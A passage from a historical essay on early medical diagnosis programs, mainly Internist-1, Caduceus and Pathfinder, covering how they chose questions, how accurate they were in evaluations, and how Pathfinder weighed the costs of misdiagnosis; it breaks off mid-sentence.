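The program assigned each finding to one of six types: history, symptoms, physical signs, and three levels of laboratory finding in increasing order of cost or danger. It moved to a more burdensome type only after it had asked all the helpful questions from the earlier types. For example, a liver biopsy might best distinguish two diseases, but the program would first ask about history, symptoms and physical signs.

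In ruling-out mode, Internist-1 did not ask for laboratory results. If it ran out of history and examination questions while five or more diseases were still close, it switched to a variant called "narrow". This variant reduced the list to the top two diseases and used the discriminating strategy, which could request laboratory tests.

Pople explains this caution by noting that the program often started on the wrong problem and moved to a better one as answers came in. If it had requested expensive tests early, they might have been for diseases that it would soon drop.

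This ordering treats cost much more roughly than Gorry did. Internist-1 used cost only to decide what to ask first, and did not weigh it against the benefit of a test. It could therefore ask many low-cost questions of little use before requesting the test that would settle the diagnosis. But its designers did not have to put the harm from a biopsy and the harm from a wrong diagnosis on the same scale, which Gorry had found so hard.

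The stored relationships between findings also affected the order of questions. Some were preconditions for a question. For example, the program would not normally suggest a lymph node biopsy unless the nodes were swollen. Others were warnings against a test, such as a needle biopsy of the liver in a patient with fewer than 50,000 platelets (the blood cells that stop bleeding), or prevented a misleading answer. In MYCIN, this depended on the order of the conditions in its rules, but Internist-1 stored each relationship as a separate entry that every disease could use.

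Internist-1 recalculated its scores only after each small group of questions, because scoring every disease and finding the rival diagnoses took too long to repeat after every answer. A full case took the user 60 to 90 minutes, including the time to translate the patient's record into the program's fixed vocabulary.

### When to stop

Internist-1 required a 90-point lead for a diagnosis, slightly more than the 80 points a disease gained from a finding that proved it. One such finding could still be enough, because a rival disease that did not explain it lost points. If the finding had an import of 5, the rival would lose 40 points, for a total shift of 120 points between the two diseases.

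When the useful questions ran out before any disease had such a lead, what the program did depended on its mode. In pursuing mode, it concluded the leading diagnosis anyway. It did this in the case that began with a choice between two liver diseases. After diagnosing chronic active hepatitis and then a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, the program was pursuing hepatic encephalopathy. It asked for a measurement from the spinal fluid, but nobody had taken a sample. With nothing else to ask, it concluded that the patient had encephalopathy.

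In ruling-out or discriminating mode, the program deferred the decision. It set the relevant findings aside, as if one of the rivals had explained them, and moved on to another problem. Pople reports that solving the second problem often helped the program make progress when it returned to the first. If it still could not decide, it printed the rivals in order of their scores.

The session ended when every unexplained finding had an import of 2 or less. Unlike Gorry's program, Internist-1 could not withdraw a diagnosis it had concluded, even if later answers contradicted it.

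### A case of leptospirosis

*Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) presents a case, with comments, in which the program changes modes several times. The patient was a man between 26 and 55 whose doctors had already diagnosed systemic leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals. The user typed in 25 findings, including fever, jaundice, vomiting, weak legs, spider angiomata, signs of kidney failure, a history of alcoholism and contact with rabbits or other small mammals.

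**Ruling out.** The program began with five liver diseases and left the findings about animals and the kidney measurements for later. Chronic active hepatitis ranked first and alcoholic hepatitis second. The printed profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists 14 of the patient's 25 findings, worth 47 points, 20 of them from the alcoholism and the spider angiomata. The program asked whether the jaundice came and went and whether the patient had lost more than 10% of his weight, and both answers were no.

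The list hardly changed, except that infectious mononucleosis replaced a form of cirrhosis. The program again tried to rule out diseases, asking about four kinds of abdominal pain, and the patient had none of them. According to the printed profile, three of these answers lowered the score of alcoholic hepatitis by a total of 15 points, in addition to the 7 points it lost because the patient had not lost weight.

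The other liver diseases lost points too, although the questions were meant to eliminate only one or two of the five. A different problem now ranked first. Its leading diagnosis was systemic leptospirosis, and the only close rival was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect many organs. The program now counted the contact with animals, which it had been disregarding, as evidence and left the jaundice for later.

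**Discriminating.** The program looked for findings that would separate the two diseases. It asked about vomiting or coughing up blood, shaking chills, paralysis on both sides of the face, an enlarged spleen and swollen lymph nodes on a chest X-ray. Before asking about an enlarged spleen, it asked whether a surgeon had removed the spleen, because in that case the lack of an enlarged spleen would be misleading. The patient had only the shaking chills, which Pople credits with separating the two scores.

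**Pursuing.** No other disease was now within 45 points of leptospirosis, but its lead had not yet reached 90 points. In this mode the program could ask for any test, and it asked whether an agglutination test had found antibodies to the bacterium in the patient's blood. The test was positive, which was enough to settle the diagnosis. The program still asked for blood and urine cultures, because they belonged to the same group of questions. It then concluded that the patient had systemic leptospirosis and removed the findings that the disease explained.

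The jaundice, enlarged liver and spider angiomata remained. The new liver list had seven entries, and leptospirosis of the liver, which was on neither of the earlier liver lists, was second. To rule out candidates, the program asked nine questions about the patient's history and physical signs. The most useful answer was that the illness had begun abruptly, which counted against the chronic liver diseases.

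Two candidates were left, leptospirosis of the liver and a blocked bile duct. To discriminate between them, the program asked for the levels of two enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells. Both were high, which made other diseases candidates again, and the program had no more helpful questions that could be answered without laboratory tests. It therefore narrowed the list to leptospirosis of the liver and acute viral hepatitis and asked for more blood results. The user now reported a white-cell count above 30,000, and the program accepted it alongside the count of between 14,000 and 30,000 entered at the start.

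**Pursuing.** Leptospirosis of the liver was now far enough ahead for the program to conclude it without another question.

For the kidney trouble, the program tried to rule out diseases from a list of six, with leptospirosis of the kidney first. It asked at least twenty more questions without reaching a conclusion, and the list was much the same when the user interrupted the session. Pople thought that most experienced physicians would have considered a single infection of several organs from the beginning, because the patient had a fever, liver and kidney trouble and recent contact with wild animals.

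## How accurate was Internist-1, and why did it go wrong?

Miller and colleagues tested Internist-1 on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program identified 25 of the patients' 43 major diseases. The treating doctors identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal identified 35.

### Choosing and entering the cases

The test cases were clinicopathological conferences from the Massachusetts General Hospital, in which an expert works through a patient's record and offers a diagnosis before a pathologist reveals the answer. The Pittsburgh group had already used hundreds of cases, many from this series, to develop the program. They tested it on cases from 1969, a year they had not used, and left the disease profiles unchanged until the test was over.

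They read the final diagnoses of 42 cases from that year and rejected every case with a major disease that had no profile, which left 19. This made sense for a test of the program's reasoning, since it could never diagnose a disease without a profile. But a doctor with a new patient can't make the same check, because the final diagnosis isn't known yet. In the 23 rejected cases, Internist-1 would have missed at least one major disease however well it reasoned.

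Miller and colleagues say that the excluded diseases were neither rarer nor more complex than the rest. But the selection probably favoured patients with fewer diseases, because each extra disease was another possible reason to reject a case. The group assumed three major diseases per case when explaining why so few cases qualified, while the 19 cases they kept averaged 2.3.

For each case, the evaluators entered only the findings that the expert discussant had, which excluded the pathologist's results. But they had already read the final diagnoses, which could have influenced how they translated the records into the program's vocabulary.

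This set-up tested the program's ranking of diseases much more than its questions. In the published example from 1969, Internist-1 had to choose between two liver diseases. The user entered 50 findings that were present and 15 that were absent before the program asked anything, and Miller and colleagues think the program had probably almost reached its first diagnosis by then. When it asked about cholesterol, the user had to reply that the result was unavailable because the journal had not printed one. The hospital's doctors had already decided what to examine, and the evaluation gives no figures on how many questions the program asked or how useful they were.

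### The results

A disease counted as major if it was central to the patient's illness. Diseases that doctors had already treated successfully, or that the record only partly described, counted as minor. A diagnosis counted as correct if the pathologists confirmed it or if everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome.

Miller and colleagues also separated definitive diagnoses, which the program or doctor stated outright, from tentative ones, each the top entry on a list of diseases still under consideration. If the right disease was second on the list, the diagnosis counted as wrong.

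| | Internist-1 | Treating clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive and correct | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Tentative and correct | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Major diseases missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Definitive but wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tentative but wrong | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Internist-1 made fewer definitive diagnoses than the doctors, but those it made were about as reliable. Of its 22, 17 were correct (77%), compared with 23 of the clinicians' 31 (74%) and 29 of the discussants' 40 (73%). Its main weakness was the number of diseases it missed.

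Of the 18 diseases the program missed, the clinicians and the discussants both identified seven. The program also found seven that the clinicians, the discussants or both had missed. A doctor might therefore have gained something by consulting it, but would also have had to recognize its 11 wrong diagnoses.

The difference of three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians is too small to show that either was more accurate. The program's success rate of 58% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the 43 diagnoses were independent, and they are not, because many patients contributed more than one. The difference of ten diagnoses between the program and the discussants is harder to explain by chance.

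The journal published these cases because they were difficult, so the percentages don't measure how the program would have done in an ordinary clinic. Miller and colleagues say that such cases should not be used to validate a program for clinical use. They judged that Internist-1 performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the discussants, and concluded that it was "not sufficiently reliable for clinical applications".

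### Faults in the profiles and scores

Internist-1's most common error, which it made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once it had diagnosed a disease, it treated every finding on that disease's profile as explained, even though the profiles included conditions that make a disease more likely as well as the disease's effects.

In one case, the program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy and used this to explain the patient's low blood potassium. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Instead, it removed the finding from its calculations. An error like this can cause the program to miss a second disease, because the finding no longer leads it to ask about one.

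Pople gives another example. High pressure in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, can make a patient vomit blood, but only if it has first produced varices (swollen veins) in the gullet. Internist-1's profile for the condition listed both the varices and the vomiting. The program could therefore attribute the vomiting to high portal pressure even in a patient without varices.

Like the simple Bayes model, Internist-1 also counted some evidence twice. Patients with a high level of conjugated bilirubin (a bile pigment) in their blood usually have bilirubin in their urine too. Internist-1 gave alcoholic hepatitis 10 points for each finding, although the second adds little to the first. According to Miller and colleagues, this gave too much support to the most common explanation for a group of findings.

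Many weak findings could also outweigh a more specific one. Five findings with an evoking strength of 1 added 20 points, as many as a single finding for which the disease was the most common cause. Pople reports that, for this reason, the program sometimes set aside important findings and worked on less significant ones.

Leaving a finding out of a disease's profile could greatly lower the correct diagnosis's score because, as Myers explains, the program assumed that the disease never produces a missing finding. Suppose a finding has an import of 4 and should have had an evoking strength of 2. If someone leaves it out of the profile, the disease loses 20 points instead of gaining 10. That 30-point difference is a third of the lead the program required for a diagnosis. Myers adds that running more cases exposed many of these omissions.

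Other errors arose because the program had no way to represent part of what doctors know:

- **Anatomy.** In one case, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not tell pressure from an enlarged pancreas from pressure from an enlarged liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.
- **Severity.** This contributed to two failures. One involved a low potassium level and the other the extent to which vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, had affected an organ system.
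- **Time.** Miller compares two patients who both have a fever, pain around the navel and pain in the lower right abdomen. In one, the pain begins at the navel and moves, and the fever follows within hours, as in appendicitis. The other has had the lower pain and the fever for a long time before the navel starts to hurt, as can happen in Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The only difference between the two lists of findings would be "acute" or "chronic" abdominal pain.

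The designers could work around the problem with time by creating a special finding, such as a blood transfusion two to six months before hepatitis B, but doing this often becomes unwieldy. Sherman points out that short stature would need separate entries for onset at birth, in childhood and in adolescence, along with all the relationships between them.

Miller and colleagues also criticize the program for its "tunnel vision", because it considered only one set of rival diseases at a time. If a patient had two related diseases, neither could count as evidence for the other until the program had diagnosed one of them. A doctor can notice that two uncertain diagnoses fit together and become more confident of both.

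### Faults in the questioning

The order of Internist-1's questions depended on its scores, because it always worked on the problem that contained the top-ranked disease. Pople writes that in complex cases it often began with a wholly inappropriate problem and could spend far too long on it. He says this rarely led to a wrong diagnosis, because the program usually found the right problem in the end. The main drawback was the extra time it took the user, in sessions that could already last 90 minutes.

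These false starts also made the program delay expensive tests. If it had chosen a better problem at the start, it could have requested a decisive test sooner.

Gorry's program had let a doctor name a disease to investigate. According to Sherman, Internist-1 gave neither the user nor the person who built its database a way to change what it pursued, so a doctor who could see that it was investigating the wrong diseases had to keep answering its questions.

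Pople describes another problem with the lists of rival diseases. A doctor who sees a patient with jaundice, itching, pale stools and a raised level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase will recognize that bile is not flowing properly and know how to investigate. Internist-1 could list suitable diseases for the same patient, but it built a new list for each case, with no name for the problem and no stored advice about it. It therefore chose its questions by the same general rules whether the problem was in the liver or the lungs.

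The program also couldn't explain its reasoning. Myers recalls that students often wanted to know why it had asked a particular question. They could get a rough answer by looking up the finding's ratings in the disease profiles. This explained why the finding was relevant to a disease, but not why the program was considering that disease instead of the one the student had in mind.

### Caduceus

Pople designed a successor, first called Internist-II and then Caduceus, that would compare combinations of diseases. He thought the hardest part of diagnosis was deciding which findings belonged together and which set of diseases to choose from. Most earlier programs left this to the doctor. Internist-1 attempted it, but considered only one answer at a time.

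The new program needed to know about causes so that it could check whether a disease explained a finding. This created a difficulty the Pittsburgh group had already met in their first, abandoned program. The more detailed the network of causes, the harder it is to notice that two findings share a cause. In a simplified network that Pople drew, a cause could be five links away from a finding, and there were nine routes between pallor and cirrhosis. He expected a cause to be a dozen or more links away in a complete network.

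His solution was to add shortcuts, which he called planning links. Each of these connects a finding directly to a broad category that contains some of its possible causes. Jaundice, for example, has a link to disease of the liver and bile ducts, and so does pallor. The program would look for a common explanation in two stages:

1. Follow the shortcuts to find a category where two or more findings meet.
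2. Trace the detailed causes between the findings and that category to see whether one mechanism could account for them.

A disease could belong to several categories at once, which Internist-1's classification had not allowed. Some findings would also establish the category of a disease without identifying the disease itself. An enlarged liver, for instance, would show that the liver or bile ducts were involved.

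Pople illustrates the method with a patient who has pallor, bleeding in the gut, too much bilirubin and high pressure in the portal vein. Caduceus would first treat these as four separate problems, then try joining them. For example, the high pressure might have caused varices that bled, and the blood loss might explain the pallor. The program would keep several such combinations and compare them.

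If a doctor then looked into the gullet and found no varices, Caduceus would drop every combination that relied on them and turn to combinations in which the bleeding had a separate cause. Internist-1 could not do this because it could not withdraw a diagnosis.

This would have changed the choice of questions too. Caduceus could ask about an assumption that differed between the leading combinations, such as whether the patient had varices. It could also narrow down a cause in stages. For a patient with jaundice, a blood test would first show which form of bilirubin was raised. If it was the conjugated form, measurements of liver enzymes might show whether the trouble was blocked bile flow or damaged liver cells. Routine tests could rule out many diseases before anyone considered a biopsy. Pople also wanted doctors to be able to enter their own interpretation of a case and have the program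 criticize it.

Pople estimated that there would be about ten million combinations for ten partial descriptions of a patient's illness and more than a trillion for twenty, so the program would have to search only the most promising ones. He suggested starting with those that left the fewest separate problems. This rule would put a patient with two unrelated diseases at a disadvantage, so Pople wanted to use it only to decide what to investigate first, not to make the final diagnosis.

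He was less definite about how to compare equally simple combinations. He mentioned the average strength of their links, the strength of the weakest link and the prior probabilities of the diseases, but did not choose among these measures or say how to combine them. This gap was important because the program had to identify the leading combinations before it could select an assumption to test.

According to a federal grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the group had developed the new diagnostic procedure. Over the next five years, they planned to rebuild the program's medical knowledge to suit the procedure, extend it to all the major diseases of internal medicine and much of neurology, and formally test the program.

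Miller writes that Myers soon became frustrated with rebuilding the profiles. Medical articles had no standard way to describe how a disease develops or how severe it becomes, and few published case series included such descriptions at all. Myers had already spent the equivalent of ten years' full-time work on the Internist-1 profiles, and he said he did not have another "person-century" left for the new ones. In the mid-1980s he and Miller turned to Quick Medical Reference, a program for personal computers that kept the old profiles, while Pople continued with Caduceus.

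### The response and Miller's lessons

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the evaluation with an editorial, "The Computer and Clinical Judgment", by Octo Barnett, who had worked with Gorry on sequential diagnosis. In 1987, the journal published a discouraging assessment of the whole field, "Artificial Intelligence in Medicine", by Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits. They wrote that few, if any, programs had an active role as consultants to physicians. They found doctors' scepticism understandable but still saw grounds for hope.

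Few doctors used Internist-1 either, partly because it was hard to access. To run a case directly, a doctor needed an account on a computer at Stanford, which required support from a federal grant. Pople had blamed the lack of use of other programs on their need for the doctor to supply the right list of diseases, but Internist-1 made its own lists, so that can't be the whole explanation.

Looking back in 2010, Miller criticized the idea behind Internist-1 as well as the program's faults. He called this idea the "Greek Oracle" model, in which the doctor hands over a complete case and waits for the answer. He argued that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, so most do not need a program to take over the entire diagnosis. They are more likely to want help with one part of it, such as identifying which diseases could explain two puzzling findings together.

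Miller credits the profiles' long life partly to Myers's decision to base them on published reports. The profiles also went out of date slowly, because Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by only 1–3% a year, whereas the best treatment may change within a few years.

Myers had been so important to the project that the profiles might have depended on his exceptional memory and knowledge. Nunzia Giuse, who joined the group in the 1980s, later tested whether other people could produce them. She and her colleagues had clinical experts at seven sites write a profile of perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, using the same 109 articles and software that guided them through the method. Miller reports that the profiles were remarkably similar. However, the study covered only one disease, and the experts did not have to find the articles, which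 was a large part of writing a profile.

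## How did Pathfinder choose its questions?

Pathfinder helped pathologists diagnose diseases in surgically removed lymph nodes. The pathologist examined a slice of the node under a microscope, entered the findings, and could have the program suggest what to look for next. David Heckerman, Eric Horvitz and Larry Fagan at Stanford began the project in 1983 with Bharat Nathwani of the University of Southern California, a specialist in lymph-node disease who supplied most of the medical knowledge.

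Most pathologists examine tissue from every part of the body, and many find lymph nodes especially hard. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The specialists agreed with one another, but for the diseases most often misdiagnosed, they had to change as many as 65% of the general pathologists' diagnoses. A general pathologist can refer a difficult case to a specialist, but this takes time and money, and it is impossible when a surgeon needs an answer while the patient is still under anaesthesia.

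Mononucleosis, a harmless infection, can look like Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and mistaking either one for the other can be serious. A patient with Hodgkin's disease has about a 90% chance of a cure with immediate treatment, but less than 20% if a wrong diagnosis delays treatment until major symptoms appear. A patient with mononucleosis who is misdiagnosed with Hodgkin's disease goes through painful, expensive and unnecessary cancer treatment.

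Pathologists make such mistakes because they misread what is under the microscope or weigh the evidence badly. Pathfinder dealt mainly with the weighing. It covered 25 benign diseases, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas, 18 other lymphomas and 10 cancers that had spread from elsewhere, and it used more than 130 findings to tell them apart. Most findings came from the microscope, and the rest from the patient's history, the laboratory and expensive immunological tests. Each finding had two to ten possible values. For example, necrosis (dead tissue) could be absent, present or prominent.

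The program assumed that each specimen contained exactly one of these diseases. This assumption was more reasonable than in general medicine because two diseases in the same patient almost always appear in different nodes, or in different parts of one node. It also made all the diseases on Pathfinder's list alternatives to one another, so the program did not have to search for competing diagnoses as Internist-1 did.

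A question is useful only if the person answering it understands its words in the same way as the person who supplied the probabilities. At first, even the specialists used the words differently. One called Sternberg-Reed cells, the large abnormal cells typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five of them in a four-square-centimetre section, while another allowed up to ten. Four specialists therefore worked out a definition for each value of each finding, and Nathwani decided when they could not agree.

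### From a fixed route to a changing list

The earliest version of Pathfinder used if-then rules and followed a fixed route through them. Nathwani found it frustrating because many of its questions did not help distinguish between the diseases still on the list. The rules also took no account of uncertainty. Heckerman and his colleagues thought they might be able to fix this by adding MYCIN's certainty factors, but that would not have removed the irrelevant questions, so they gave up the rules.

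They then read about Internist-1 and Gorry's work and built a new version modelled on Internist-1. *Diagnostic Strategies in the Hypothesis-Directed PATHFINDER System* (Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues, 1984) names Internist-1 as the original inspiration. Its subjects include how to choose questions, cope with inaccurate data, and justify each question to the pathologist.

A consultation followed this cycle:

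1. The pathologist entered a few striking findings.
2. The program ranked the diseases that could explain them.
3. If the pathologist asked for advice, the program listed the findings that would do most to narrow the list.
4. The pathologist reported one or more of these findings, or something else, and the program ranked the diseases again.

The cycle ended when only one disease remained, when there was nothing left to ask, or when the pathologist decided that more information was not worth the trouble. Pathfinder's user, unlike Internist-1's, could ignore the program's recommendations and enter findings in any order.

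Pathfinder kept Internist-1's principle that the diseases currently under suspicion should determine the next question. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989) write in *Update on the Pathfinder Project* that the program selected questions using "strategies, or modes" that took account of the current list of suspected diseases. But the team disliked Internist-1's scores, which had no theoretical basis, and looked for another way to rank diseases.

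Early versions of Pathfinder chose questions using information theory, as Gorry's kidney program had done for questions that carried little risk or expense. Unlike Internist-1's rules, this method accounts for how likely each answer is and how it would change the probability of every disease on the list. It also handles findings with several possible values without special rules.

### Questions a pathologist could follow

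The most informative question can be hard to understand. Early versions of Pathfinder always worked with individual diseases, and users found some of its behaviour confusing. In their 1989 update, Heckerman and colleagues report that pathologists tended to think about groups of similar diseases and preferred to work through the parts of the problem in a particular order.

A simple example shows the conflict. Suppose four diseases are equally likely, two of them benign (B1 and B2) and two malignant (M1 and M2). The pathologist can look at one of two findings. Finding K has three values: one always occurs in B1, another always occurs in M1, and the third always occurs in both B2 and M2. Finding L has two values, one for the benign diseases and one for the malignant ones.

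| | Finding K | Finding L |
|---|---|---|
| Average uncertainty left about the disease | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Average uncertainty left about whether it is malignant | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Average number of findings needed for a certain diagnosis | 1.5 | 2 |

The last row assumes that another finding can always separate the final two diseases. A program designed to reduce uncertainty about the individual diseases would choose K, which settles the diagnosis immediately for half of the patients. But a pathologist might wonder why the program asked about K, which groups a benign disease with a malignant one, whereas the purpose of L is obvious. Choosing L requires an average of half a question more per patient.

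Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (1986), in *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy to Facilitate the Explanation*, tried to simplify a strategy that maximized information so that it could be explained. They changed how the program reasoned, because the original calculation would have been complicated for the pathologist however clearly it was described.

The team asked several pathologists how they divided up a diagnosis. Their answers gave different hierarchies, each of which split the work into a series of smaller, increasingly detailed problems. A program can use such a hierarchy by adding up the probabilities of the diseases in each group and looking for the finding that best separates the groups. In the example, it would combine B1 with B2 and M1 with M2, and so choose L. Once it knew which group was right, it would turn to the diseases within that group. Working with groups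 also made the calculation faster.

The pathologists divided the work differently, so no single hierarchy would have suited everyone. By 1989, the user could choose how to group the diseases on the list and change the grouping during a case. In *Heuristic Abstraction in the Decision-Theoretic Pathfinder System*, Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (1989) respond to the criticism that programs based on probability and utility were inflexible and unnatural. They describe a program that could reason about any class of diseases, at a level of detail the user controlled, and follow "strategic scripts" already familiar to physicians.

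Even an informative question is useless if pathologists ignore it because they cannot see its point. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) argue that people are unlikely to act on a recommendation without a basic understanding of the analysis behind it. They point out that several early Bayesian programs had diagnosed as well as experts but had not gained acceptance.

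Pathfinder's designers ranked diseases by the rules of probability because people, including experts, make mistakes when they weigh uncertain evidence. But they copied experts when deciding how to break up the problem. Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues (1990) wrote in *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology* that the scientific goal of the work was to describe expert pathologists' strategies in the terms of computer science. This combination seems sensible to the extent that following an expert's order of questions adds little work. In the example it adds half a question, and most of Pathfinder's questions required only another look through the microscope. None of these publications reports how many extra questions the groupings added in practice.

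An obvious question can also be the better one. Suppose that mistaking a benign disease for a malignant one, or the reverse, has a loss of 100, and that other mistakes do no harm. Without more information, the expected loss is 50. Asking about K lowers it to 25, and asking about L lowers it to zero. L is the better question, even though K gives more information about the disease, because L settles whether the disease is benign or malignant, which is what matters to the patient in this example. A program has to take losses into account to measure this advantage.

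### A price for every misdiagnosis

Heckerman and his colleagues came to share Gorry's objection to choosing questions by information content alone, because some misdiagnoses of lymph node disease do much more harm than others. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease, which is bacterial, mainly exposes the patient to several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, whereas mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection is often fatal.

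They therefore gave Pathfinder a utility for each pairing of the disease a patient has with the disease the pathologist names. This is Gorry's table of losses with the sign reversed. The utility accounted for how long the patient would live, the pain of the disease and its treatment, the distress to the patient and family, and the cost of treatment and disability. With 62 diseases, 3,782 misdiagnoses are possible, and the team asked Nathwani to judge each one separately, imagining that he was the patient.

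The hardest part was finding a unit that could measure both trivial and fatal mistakes. The team used a method by the decision analyst Ronald Howard in which the price of a risk is proportional to its size only for small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000. Above some level of risk, no amount of money would persuade a person to accept it. If the price were always proportional, someone who would accept $1,000 to take a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would also agree to certain death for $10 million.

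To set the loss from a serious mistake, Nathwani answered questions about an imaginary pill. He might suppose that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had misdiagnosed it as mononucleosis. The pill would cure him with probability 1 − *p* and kill him immediately and painlessly with probability *p*. The loss was the value of *p* at which he had no preference between taking the pill and staying as he was.

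For minor mistakes, Nathwani said how much he would pay to avoid the consequences. The team converted these amounts into micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics were as bad as 5 micromorts, and their utility was 1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995.

The $20 came from asking what he would pay to avoid chances of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000. His answers were proportional to the risk to within a factor of two. But the smallest of those risks was 200 times as large as 5 micromorts, so using the same rate for a course of antibiotics was a considerable extrapolation.

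Because minor and major harms were on the same scale, the program could weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one. Suppose a patient has a 1-in-1,000 chance of syphilis. If antibiotics are as bad as 5 micromorts, treating the patient is worthwhile if leaving syphilis untreated is worse than a 0.5% chance of death.

Pathfinder then chose questions by the same one-step lookahead as Gorry and Barnett's program, ranking each unreported finding by its value of information minus its cost. Subtracting the cost is exact only for people whose attitude to a gamble stays the same when every outcome improves or worsens by the same amount. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, assumed that this condition approximately held.

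The calculation was much larger than Gorry's. If 130 findings had an average of four values each, the program would need 520 sets of disease probabilities before recommending anything, and for each set it would have to calculate the expected loss of 62 possible diagnoses. That takes about two million multiplications, even when looking only one finding ahead.

According to Heckerman, the cost of an observation included money, delay and tedium. The team measured costs in dollars and converted them at Nathwani's rate, so a $100 test had to reduce the expected loss by more than 5 micromorts to be worth doing. Unlike Internist-1, Pathfinder could therefore recommend an expensive test before a cheap one if the expensive test's benefit was large enough, or never recommend the expensive test if its benefit was too small.

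### Whose preferences?

Heckerman and his colleagues saw the pathologist as a provider of information, so they argued that the utilities should be the patient's. The best diagnosis can depend on these utilities. In the 1992 article, they describe a patient with a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. Whether to start treatment or wait for clearer signs depends on how the patient weighs an invasive treatment that is probably unnecessary against a delay that might be fatal.

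Questioning every patient about imaginary pills would have taken far too long, so the team used Nathwani's answers for everyone. They also stopped the program from recommending a diagnosis, and it showed only the probabilities of the diseases and the findings worth looking for. The designers hoped that pathologists would start to report their uncertainty as probabilities, and that patients and all their doctors would eventually make the decision together.

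This solution works only if the recommended questions do not depend much on the patient's preferences. The team tested this informally by building a second version with a much simpler utility table, which assigned 1 if the true disease and the stated disease were both benign or both malignant, and 0 otherwise. The two versions often recommended similar findings. Heckerman and colleagues concluded that the questions, unlike the diagnoses, were insensitive to the utilities.

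A made-up example shows how this can happen. Take the patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, and suppose that missing it is as bad as a 60% chance of death. Finding R is present in 90% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10% of those with mononucleosis. Finding S is present in 60% and 30%. Three patients differ only in how much they dread unnecessary cancer treatment:

| Loss from unnecessary treatment | Best diagnosis now | Value of finding R | Value of finding S |
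|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Hodgkin's disease | 0.0345 | 0.0075 |
| 0.10 | Mononucleosis | 0.0450 | 0.0090 |
| 0.20 | Mononucleosis | 0.0360 | 0 |

The best diagnosis differs between the first and second patients, but R is far more valuable than S for all three patients. R separates the two diseases so much better that no set of preferences could put S ahead. Preferences could matter more when findings separate different pairs of diseases, but only if patients disagreed enormously. Few people would consider a needless course of antibiotics as bad as an untreated cancer, so a finding that might reveal the cancer would usually come first.

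Heckerman and colleagues suggest a different reason why the utilities have less influence on the choice of a question than on the choice of a diagnosis. The choice of a diagnosis depends only on the probabilities and the utilities, whereas the choice of a question also depends on how informative each finding is and what it costs. This is plausible, but the influence of the utilities could still be large.

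The table also shows that preferences can affect when to stop asking, even if they do not affect which question comes first. Finding S has some value for the first two patients but none for the third, because that patient would refuse cancer treatment whatever the result.

The second version did not represent another patient either, because no patient would consider all mistakes between benign diseases harmless. The crude table often led to similar questions, which is encouraging, but tables from several real patients would have provided a more direct test. The team gave no figures for how often the recommendations matched or how much worse the questions were when they didn't.

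The rate for converting dollars into risk is another preference, and changing the table of misdiagnoses does not test it. Suppose a test costs $100 and has a value of 20 micromorts. At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, the cost equals 5 micromorts, so the test is worthwhile. For a patient who would pay only $2 to avoid a micromort, perhaps because they have less money, the cost equals 50 micromorts and the test is not worthwhile. The rate makes little difference for findings the pathologist can see on the slide for almost nothing, but it could matter for an expensive immunological test. Tedium is a further problem because the pathologist bears it rather than the patient.

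### A diagnosis of early AIDS

A consultation in both the 1991 book and the 1992 article illustrates the later method. The screen had three windows, which showed categories of findings, the findings entered so far, and the diseases with their probabilities. Before the pathologist entered any findings, the disease window showed the prior probabilities.

The pathologist opened the category of spherical structures and chose to report what percentage of the node was occupied by follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells. The pathologist selected "more than 90%" from six possible answers, which included "not applicable", and the program revised the probabilities. The pathologist then reported that the follicles were packed back to back and had prominent polarity, meaning that their cells formed distinct zones on opposite sides.

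So far, the pathologist had chosen all the findings. The two leading diseases were the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. The pathologist asked the program for advice, and it listed the four most cost-effective findings to look for. The first was monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell with pale, plentiful contents. The pathologist reported that they were prominent, which left early AIDS as the only possible disease.

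Pathfinder must have counted early AIDS among its 25 benign diseases, since it is neither a lymphoma nor a cancer that has spread. This recommendation therefore fits poorly with the claim that utilities hardly affect the questions. The simplified version gave no penalty for confusing two benign diseases, however serious one of them was for the patient. If early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia had been the only two possibilities, it would have assigned no value to looking for monocytoid cells. It could have recommended looking for them only if a malignant disease was still on the list and the answer might have changed the choice between benign and malignant. The full table avoided this problem because it counted the harm from missing AIDS.

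Heckerman and colleagues treat the final probability of early AIDS as exactly 1, so the diagnosis follows by logic. This is true only if the four findings cannot occur together in any of the other 61 diseases. The diagnosis therefore relies heavily on the specialist's estimates of zero probability, the same danger that led Gorry to sort findings into groups.

Pathfinder justified its recommendation with a bar chart that compared the two leading diseases. For each possible answer, the length and direction of a bar showed how much the answer would shift the probability of one relative to the other:

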